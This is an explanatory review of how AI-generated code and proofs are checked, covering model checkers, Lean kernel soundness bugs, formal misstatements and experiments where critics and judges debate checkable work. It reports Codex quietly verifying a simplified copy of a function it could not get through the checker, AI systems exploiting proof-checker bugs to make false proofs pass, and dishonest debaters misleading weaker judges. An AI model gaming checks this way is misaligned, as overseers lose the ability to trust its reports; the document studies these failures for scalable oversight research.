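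Some mutants behave the same as the original program, so a test that rejects one is too strict. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each mutant behaved like the original, then tightened the tests that accepted faulty mutants and loosened those that rejected harmless ones.

Organisers can also use mutants to measure how often a critic finds faults. Suppose they plant 100 faults and the critic finds a failing input for 80 of them. If half of all programs are faulty and the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones, about one in six of the programs for which the critic finds no failing input will be faulty.

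## Compilers and proof checkers: stating the claim correctly

A compiler or proof checker that accepts a claim accepts it for every input, so the critic has no failing input to look for and must argue that the claim is too weak or describes the wrong program.

### What a successful build certifies

A successful build shows that a program follows its language's rules, including any type rules, but the program can still fail when it runs. For example, a function that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count will compile even though it divides by zero when the list is empty.

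Some compilers catch more errors than others. In C, a program that writes to the eleventh element of a ten-element array often compiles, and may corrupt whatever is next to the array in memory. Rust's compiler rejects programs that use memory after releasing it, and adds checks that stop a program if it tries to reach past the end of an array. A successful build in Rust therefore rules out most memory corruption, but not crashes. Programmers can bypass these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, so a critic might start by reading those.

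The result of a build depends on its settings. Large C projects use them to include or leave out sections of code, and the compiler doesn't check types in the sections left out. Debaters who disagree about whether a program builds need to agree on the files, the settings and the compiler version so that one run can settle the disagreement.

### Static analysers and bounded model checkers

A static analyser reads source code without running it and looks for particular faults, such as using a pointer that may point to nothing. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) describes analysers such as Infer as needing few resources to run but limited to narrow classes of property. Many analysers approximate, so they may raise false alarms or miss real faults. In a debate, a warning is better treated as a lead for the critic than as a verdict.

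A bounded model checker examines every execution up to a chosen limit. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, turns the program and the property into one logical formula, and uses a solver to look for values that break the property. If the solver finds any, the tool returns them as a counterexample that anyone can rerun. If there are none, the property holds within the limit. Deductive verification removes the limit, but it takes expertise and a lot of manual work.

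| Tool | What acceptance covers | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Every input, for the language's own rules | Code and settings |
| Static analyser | Certain kinds of fault, often approximately | Usually just the code |
| Bounded model checker | Every execution within the limits | Limits, and assumptions about the surrounding program |
| Proof checker | Every input, for the stated property | A formal statement and a proof |

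### A harness that hides the fault

Whole programs are usually too large for a bounded model checker, so engineers check one component at a time. They write a harness, which Amusuo and colleagues call a unit proof. The harness specifies which functions to include, how many times to unroll each loop, and what inputs the component may receive from the rest of the program.

In one of their examples, a function copies records into an array with ten places, but its loop runs one time too many, writing n + 1 times for n records. If the harness assumes that fewer than ten records can arrive, the loop writes at most ten times and the checker finds no fault. If the harness allows ten records, the loop writes eleven times and the checker reports the overflow. A harness that unrolls the loop only once can also miss the fault.

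*AutoSOUP* has a language model write these harnesses in small steps, while an ordinary program decides what to ask for and checks each answer. The researchers tested it on 57 functions from embedded operating systems and compared it with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which they gave the goal and the criteria for success but no method. Codex finished its work on 98.2% of the functions, but only 31.6% ended up with a harness that compiled and checked the intended function, compared with 93% for *AutoSOUP*. When Codex couldn't get the real function through the checker, it often wrote a simpler copy and checked that instead.

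A poor harness can have many verified properties, because the checker counts a property as verified if it finds no violation, even in code that the harness never reached. On average, Codex's harnesses reached 57.8 lines and had 465 verified properties, while *AutoSOUP*'s reached 108.8 lines and had 370.

Amusuo and colleagues also reintroduced 60 known vulnerabilities into the software by undoing their fixes. *AutoSOUP* exposed 40 and Codex exposed 17. Inaccurate assumptions about the surrounding program accounted for 14 of Codex's misses. *AutoSOUP* missed some because the checker reports a write that goes outside a record, but not one that spills from one field of the record into the next.

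*AutoSOUP* handles assumptions in a way that would also suit a critic in a debate. It starts with very loose assumptions, which cause many alarms. For each alarm, it proposes an assumption that would remove it, then searches the real program for a caller that breaks the assumption. In the RIOT operating system, it proposed the assumption that a piece of text would fit in its buffer, then traced the text back to a public function that never checks the length, so the overflow was real. After reviewing some of the tool's reports, the researchers confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities. A critic could check a proposer's harness in the same way, and win by naming a caller that breaks one of its assumptions and triggers the fault.

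A language model still decides whether a caller satisfies an assumption, and Amusuo and colleagues describe judging assumptions automatically as an open problem.

### Comparing a new compiler with a trusted one

Someone may also need to check a C compiler. The official definition of C is a long document in English, so there is no ready-made formal statement to prove. Instead, the debaters can compile the same program with that compiler and with an independent, established one such as GCC, run both versions and compare the results.

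The critic has to choose a program that doesn't rely on undefined behaviour. C doesn't define the result of some operations, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers may handle them differently. The input validator therefore has to reject programs that rely on such operations.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described using GCC in this way to help 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler together. Compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous job, so the copies all hit the same fault, overwrote one another's fixes and got stuck. Carlini's harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the copies could narrow those files down, much like halving a disputed computation. Faults that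 appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together needed a separate search.

Matching GCC shows only that the compilers agree on the programs tried. If both have the same fault, the comparison won't reveal it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. A statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "natural number". Checking a proof therefore means checking that a value has the right type. It works as follows:

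1. Someone writes the formal statement, using definitions from a library or their own.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands called tactics.
3. Lean turns the commands into a proof term, which spells out every step.
4. The kernel, a small program, checks that the proof term has the type given by the statement.

Only the kernel's final check of the proof term has to be trusted to get the logic right. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof term, the kernel should reject it. Keeping the kernel small makes it easier for people to inspect.

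Organisers still have to check what the proof relies on. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which can replace any missing proof and causes only a warning. A proof can also add its own axioms, and one that adds a false axiom can prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it uses `sorry`. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. An additional entry may show that the proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and so relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

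In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof that the model wrote afterwards. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry` placeholders and concluded that every step had been verified. Searching for `sorry` is a sensible first check, but it wouldn't reveal an added axiom or an incorrectly stated theorem.

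### When the kernel itself is wrong

A kernel can have bugs like any other program. Carneiro and de Moura (2021) discussed one in an early version of Lean 4. The kernel used a fast built-in routine to compute remainders, and the routine's answer differed from Lean's definition when it divided a large number by zero.

Two more serious faults came to light within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July, a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept a proof of any theorem. The fault didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Comparator rechecks the proof separately and confirms that it proves the agreed statement.

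Three days later, a repository appeared with a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof. Openwall (2026) records that on 28 July, a user traced the result to a bug in the kernel. Ramana Kumar had found that the kernel failed to check certain parts of nested types. Lean's notes for the same day describe a fix and include a warning that the bug worked even against comparator.

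Nanoda didn't have this bug, but according to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of a second, unrelated bug. Two independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, since an ordinary proof is very unlikely to run into unrelated faults in both, but they protect less well against someone who looks for a pair of faults. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting these bugs.

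Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits, a security company, used GPT-5.6 to find one in a function that cuts out part of a text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

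The Lean Kernel Arena, a public scoreboard, has made independent checkers easier to compare by running each one on valid proofs that it should accept and invalid ones that it should reject. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* lists an experimental checker that accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones. Another checker, kiota, checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 37 minutes, but the Arena shows that it gave no verdict on OpenAI's proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about the checker. That work had already uncovered one bug that could have let a false proof through.

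The organisers of a debate should assume that a debater may be looking for such faults. They can write the formal statement themselves, check the proof in a separate process, and use at least two up-to-date checkers. They can also recheck previously accepted proofs after each fix, which takes little work compared with finding the proofs.

### Statements that don't mean what they seem to

Even a perfect kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Two of Lean's conventions show how easy it is to misstate a claim.

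Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 = 0. This makes the claim that a − b + b = a false, though it looks obvious. A critic can refute it by naming a = 3 and b = 5, which make the left side 0 + 5 = 5. Adding the condition that b is no larger than a makes the claim true.

Division also has to return a value for every input, and Lean defines division by zero as zero. The claim that x/x = 1 for every real number x is therefore false, because 0/0 = 0. Adding the condition that x is not zero makes it true.

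A proposer will probably notice these two mistakes, because the proof will fail. The same conventions can also make a false claim provable without any warning, as in the last two rows of the table.

| What someone meant | Formal statement | In Lean | Revealing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking away b and adding it back gives a | a − b + b = a, for natural numbers | False | a = 3, b = 5 gives 5 |
| A number divided by itself is 1 | x/x = 1, for real numbers | False | x = 0 gives 0 |
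| No purchase overdraws the account | balance − price ≥ 0, for natural numbers | Provable | Balance 3, price 5 gives 0 |
| Some number has 0 as its reciprocal | 1/x = 0, for some real number x | Provable | x = 0 |

A shop that relied on the third statement would have a flawless proof that its customers never overspend.

### Proofs of an easier problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects his problems. The question is whether, for certain sets of bases, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of those bases. The formal statement allowed the zeroth power, which is 1 in every base. In 1996, Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version that leaves out the 1s, which Aristotle's proof didn't cover. Without the 1s,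 a set of even bases could produce only even numbers, so the harder version needs an extra condition on the bases. Erdős's later papers are ambiguous about which version he meant, so Aristotle may well have answered the question as Erdős wrote it.

The Lean files for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem contain a different mismatch. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the written paper. One lemma in the written paper controls a solution's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding lemma in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the written paper's, by a different method.

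The main theorem doesn't appear to be weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the Lean proof can't establish whether the paper's written proof is right, and they make no claim either way. Hansen told Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), that the code probably reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

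A much smaller example shows how this happens. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will tend to replace a bad argument with a good one. This does no harm in a debate about whether the theorem is true, but in a debate about whether the written proof is sound, the Lean proof will count as evidence for an unsound proof.

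### How a debate over the translation could run

Once a proof checker has accepted the proof, two debaters can still argue about whether the formal statement says what people meant. The game might go as follows:

1. The proposer gives the claim in words and in Lean, and explains which phrase each part of the formal statement translates.
2. The critic names one difference, if possible with a concrete case.
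3. Lean works out what the formal statement gives in that case.
4. The judge decides whether the words give the same answer.

In the shop example, the critic names a balance of 3 and a price of 5. Lean confirms that the formal statement allows this purchase. The judge, who may know nothing about Lean, only has to say whether someone with 3 pounds can spend 5.

Some mistakes have no such simple case, but the critic can often submit a proof about the statement. It might prove that the statement's conditions contradict one another, so that it holds only because it applies to nothing, or that the statement implies something absurd, such as that every purchase is affordable. If two people formalise the same claim separately, Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent. This is reassuring, but both people may have made the same mistake with subtraction.

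Lean can't determine what the claim's author meant. In the Erdős case, a critic could show exactly how the two versions differ, but the judge would still have to interpret an ambiguous paper.

Language models can already do some of the critic's work. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the Navier–Stokes lemma, and in under three and a half minutes it found the extra derivative and cited the page of the paper and the lines of code. With those references, a reader can compare m + 4 with m + 5 without understanding the rest of the proof. The test was easier than a real debate because the researchers named the lemma in the prompt and said they suspected a mistranslation. They don't report how often the model raises false alarms. They also still had to check both texts by hand, which they describe as very time-consuming.

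They point out that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to check that translation too. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This means no program could certify every translation. It matters less in any one debate, just as a programmer can still see that a particular short program stops.

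### Machine-written mathematics at scale

AI systems now produce formal proofs far faster than people can read them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues carried out the first large-scale test of whether generating formal proofs can solve open problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint (*Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

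On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs and that OpenAI has promised to add more. About 42% of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

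The warning proved justified within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, as Infobae reports in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with faults could be much higher because nobody had yet checked most of the rest.

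Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

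A paper without a formal proof can still contain steps that a program can check. A critic that suspects a sign error can point to the equation, and substituting one number will often show which sign is right, as x = 0 did for the polynomial.

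## Auditing a judge that reads arguments about checkable work

Organisers sometimes have a person or a language model judge checkable work, usually to learn how far they could trust the same judge on work that no program can check. They then use hidden tests or known solutions only to check the judge's verdicts. Debate tripled the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted in one such experiment and nearly halved it in another.

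### The early record

In the experiments on science fiction stories, the judges could not read the text, so an opponent could help by quoting what the other side had left out. A judge of a short program can usually see the whole problem and answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and co-authors had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and problems with images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had little or no effect in those experiments when the judge could see everything.

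Researchers at New York University tested a much wider gap in expertise by asking people who could not program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, one of them a plausible wrong answer that GPT-4 had generated. Running the function would have shown which output was correct, but the judges had only a search engine and the arguments of two language models (or one, in consultancy). The researchers wanted to simulate a future in which AI systems understand things that no human expert does.

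Five judges took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy exercises in one pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the other. The researchers then dropped the project, mainly because the models were bad at lying. On easy questions the models could not argue competently for a wrong answer, and on hard questions both sides made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions contained any hint of misleading someone. The researchers also gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's execution, but that side's mistakes were still obvious.

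In the pilots, judges did so well in consultancy, where one adviser argues unopposed, that adding an opponent could help them only a little. The researcher who reported the pilots took this as a sign that the test was invalid rather than as evidence against debate. The same caution applies to any audit, because a judge that catches clumsy lies may still be fooled by more skillful ones.

### When debate made the judge worse

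Elasky and Nakasako published a first study in February 2026. They used BigCodeBench+, their repaired version of a collection of Python tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could find both right or both wrong.

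The study's 16 conditions differed in the dataset, the models, the number of proposers and whether the debaters submitted the best of four draft speeches. The judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, it was at least as accurate when it read the answers without any speeches.

The worst results came from code debates between two GPT-5 proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdict was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges. A judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections may conclude that one of them must be right. Debate reversed 21% of the verdicts the judge had reached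 from the programs alone, and 76% of those reversals reduced the judge's accuracy.

Three months later, Elasky and colleagues attributed the inflated error rate to mistakes in the answer key. One BigCodeBench task asks for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, counting both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine values. Both debaters' programs returned ten and the judge accepted both, which counted as two errors by the judge. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

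These faults were common. The first round of repairs had already raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. A later review, which relied heavily on language models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks.

Faulty tests can't explain all of debate's losses to consultancy, though. Debate lost in 11 of the 16 conditions, and only eight of the 16 involved code, so at least three losses came from the puzzles, where the answer key is a single correct grid. In one of these, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When the debaters submitted the best of four speeches in the same setting, debate led by 80.1% to 75.0%. Rescoring the old verdicts on code with the repaired tests would show how many of the judge's apparent mistakes were real.

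### Five pairs of models

For their May study, Elasky and colleagues moved to 976 problems from *CodeContests+*, whose tests are machine-written, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The same model played both the proposer, which wrote an answer, and the critic, which decided whether to agree with it. Each then gave two speeches, and a weaker judge ruled on whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone.

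Nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. Many earlier experiments assigned the wrong answer to the consultant half the time, which can make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice.

The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge accepts right answers and how well it rejects wrong ones. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × correct uses of the verdict ÷ (2 × correct uses of the verdict + all the judge's mistakes),

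and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 82% for acceptance and 0% for rejection, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

The table applies this to Qwen3.5-35B judging the larger Qwen3.5-122B on code. It scales the study's error rates to 1,000 programs, of which 737 are correct.

| | After consultancy | After debate |
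|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right programs rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 103 | 176 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for acceptance | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| F1 for rejection | 51.4% | 74.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 69.6% | 83.2% |

On the problems that every format completed, the reported macro-F1 scores are 69.2% and 83.3%. The 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to about seven points of accuracy here. Almost all of the gain comes from the 73 wrong programs that the judge no longer accepts.

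Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The fourth column below, calculated from the study's error rates, compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that sees only the answer. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Critic's lead over the judge (points) | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, then debate |
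|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 19 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 16 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 12 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −6 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 1 | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero, but the study could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

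Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. Being better at verifying answers than at producing them wasn't enough, because that was true of the debaters in all five pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing, a judge that copied all of the critic's verdicts would have done worse than one that ignored the critic.

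The two conditions held together or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. Claude Opus produced the checking rates by classifying the judges' reasoning with a questionnaire, and no human had yet verified its classifications, but the fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be explained by classification errors.

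In the Opus puzzles, the proposer and the critic affected the judge differently. Judging from the answers alone, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. When it also read the proposer's defence, wrong rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrong acceptances rose to 27.7%, because an explanation makes it easier to recognise a correct rule but also to believe a mistaken one. Adding the critic reduced wrong acceptances to 18.5%, and wrong rejections were below 1%.

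### A bound the judge checked and a rule the judge imagined

One of the coding problems gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1. It comes from a star, in which all the other points hang directly from the top one, so the top point's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size 1.

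The proposer's program rejected a total s as too small only when it was less than the number of points, n. Given three points and a total of 3, it would output yes and build a star whose total is 5. Without a critic, the judge (Qwen3.5-35B) worked through the examples from the problem statement and one trivial two-point case, marked a list of properties as satisfied, and accepted the program.

In the debate, the critic argued from the minimum of 2n − 1. The judge rederived that minimum, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program, which passes only four of its ten hidden tests. Elasky and colleagues write in their plainer account of the study that the critic only had to raise a claim the judge could test, and that the judge didn't need to be an expert programmer.

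The gpt-oss pairing is the opposite case. For one problem, the right answer when n = 0 is 1. The proposer's program sets m to 1, doubles it while m is less than n, and prints 4 × m. When n = 0, it never doubles m, so it prints 4. The critic named this input and gave the right answer, but wrongly said the program would print 0.

The judge responded with a table of cases. In the row for n = 0, it wrote that the program has a special rule for zero and prints 1, but the program has no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

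In the failing-input game, the critic could have won both debates by submitting its input, and its mistake about the output would not have mattered.

Critics also report faults that don't exist. In another debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped the line that updates a counter, and reported an output of −1 where the program gives 3. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace. Across the pairings, critics objected wrongly to between 3.0% and 10.7% of the programs, but to no more than 1.7% of the puzzle answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what code does can easily seem plausible to a judge who isn't running it, whereas several worked examples expose a false claim about a puzzle's rule.

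### Rebuttals and the judge's instructions

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening message. For the larger Qwen pairing, the short version cost an estimated 2.1 cents per problem and the full debate 5.9 cents. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

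A second consultant did not work as well as the critic. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be due to chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The judge's instructions mattered more. They originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the program independently, which backfired in some debates. In one, both debaters correctly said that the program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a supposed memory error that the preceding line of code prevents.

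The researchers removed these instructions and had the same judge reread the larger Qwen pairing's debates. Macro-F1 rose from 69.2% to 77.4% for consultancy but only from 83.3% to 84.7% for debate, so the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain came from instructions that handicapped the judge when no critic was present. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle debates with the simpler instructions, so those two gains may be inflated too. With gpt-oss, the same change lowered the scores, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read.

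The critic also helped a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, the gain from debate was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 with the simpler ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. An audit result therefore applies to one combination of critic, judge and instructions.

### A few fact checks can do harm

A 2026 experiment on fictional worlds suggests that giving the judge a little access to a checker, as a remedy for invented facts, can make things worse. Two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one arguing honestly and the other dishonestly, debated 106 questions about three invented continents. The debaters had a page-long description of the continent. The judge saw only their statements, but it could ask a fact source whether the description supported a particular claim. Each question went through three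 debates, making 318 in all.

| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

With two questions, the 70B judge picked the dishonest side in about 30 debates, compared with six when it could ask nothing.

The fact source was a language model, and it made mistakes. It was supposed to answer "not addressed" when the description didn't settle a claim. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the source answered "no" instead of "not addressed". Answers like this discredited true statements by the honest debater and accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

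The 8B judge more often drew the wrong conclusion from a correct answer. It checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a yes, and judged that the dishonest side had the better case. About 80% of its new errors followed this pattern.

A program that searched the text or ran a test would give fewer false answers than the model did. But a judge could still ask about the wrong claim, as it can when quotations are certified.

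The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that 20 questions are better than none. If the judge's true error rate were still 1.9%, as it was with no questions, it would judge 39 independent debates without a mistake almost half the time. The score is better evidence that 20 questions are better than two, because at the two-question error rate of 9.4% this would happen only about 2% of the time.

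### Checks with no evidence behind them

A judging system can also check every claim it is given without gaining any information. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) tested a published system called MARCH on pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle fault. For each program, a language model writes an opinion of it, a second copy turns that opinion into a list of small claims, and a third copy judges each claim without seeing the original opinion. MARCH then picks the program that has more of its claims upheld, without running either program.

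MARCH picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, less than the 50% expected from chance, because it usually declared a tie. When Aly and colleagues asked the same underlying model directly which program was right, it chose correctly 73.4% of the time.

They trace the failure to two unmet requirements. The evidence has to be independent of the answer under review, since otherwise the model rereads the answer and agrees with it. It also has to differ between the two candidates. Suppose one leap-year program includes the century rule and another omits it. Checking that a program returns either true or false for every year doesn't help choose between them, because both do. Running both programs on 1900 does help, because they return different results. MARCH asked the same questions about both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, and the model that judged the claims agreed with 80.7% of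 them.

Aly and colleagues had the system decline to decide whenever it had asked identical questions about both programs, since those questions can't tell the programs apart. With this rule, it answered 50.6% of comparisons and was right in 36.9% of those. By these figures, it had previously been right in only about 4% of the comparisons it now declined. The rule needs no answer key and applies before the system uses any computation to check the claims. It makes a bad judge less misleading, but asking the model directly is still far more accurate.

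### Critics that can run code

A critic that can run code has evidence that doesn't come from the answer it is criticising. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes in data cleaning. A proposer reads a messy table and lists operations to tidy it, such as putting every date in the same format. A critic challenges the list, and the proposer revises it. There is no separate judge, but the proposer does a similar job when it decides which objections to accept.

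The score is the share of operations that refer to columns that exist in the table. The Claude results come from 84 tasks, except in the last row, and the Qwen results come from 47.

| Arrangement | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| Critic can only write objections | 74.3% | 79.3% |
| Critic can run code on the table | 81.7% | 93.0% |
| Critic can run code, and proposer accepts only objections that cite evidence from the data | 86.7% | not reported |
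| Proposer checks its own list by running code | 80.1% | not reported |

In a separate sample of transcripts, Claude accepted 95.3% of a text-only critic's objections, and about half of the operations it added in response had no basis in the data. Letting the critic run code removed the harm, but the proposer and critic together did significantly better than the proposer alone only when Parmar and colleagues also made the proposer demand evidence. Code alone was not enough, since a proposer that used it to check its own work did no better than before.

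The score also has a specification gap, because an operation can refer to a real column and still do the wrong thing to it. A higher score therefore means fewer references to nonexistent columns, but not necessarily cleaner data.

Parmar and colleagues also propose a condition for when a critic helps. Let g be the chance that an item is right before the critic sees it, c the chance that the critic judges it correctly, and r the chance that the proposer repairs an error once the critic has caught it. The critic helps if it rescues more items than it damages:

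(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c).

Suppose 80% of items start out right and half of the errors the critic catches are fixed. A critic that is right 90% of the time fixes 9% of all items and damages 8%. At 85% accuracy, it fixes 8.5% and damages 12%.

If a judge can only accept or reject, reversing a wrong verdict always corrects it, so r is 1. If g is now the judge's own accuracy and the judge always follows the critic, the condition simplifies to c > g, so the critic must be right more often than the judge. Elasky and colleagues found essentially this dividing line between pairings.

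Parmar and colleagues report that their condition correctly predicts the direction of debate's effect on all nine kinds of task they studied. But this is a fairly loose test, because they classify c only as high or low for the comparison.

A judge can also run the code itself. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a judge for a verdict on a program. If the judge rejects the program for any reason other than a failure to compile, it must also give an input that makes the program fail. The judge can run its own tests but never sees the official tests. Separate software checks whether the input obeys the problem's rules and breaks the program.

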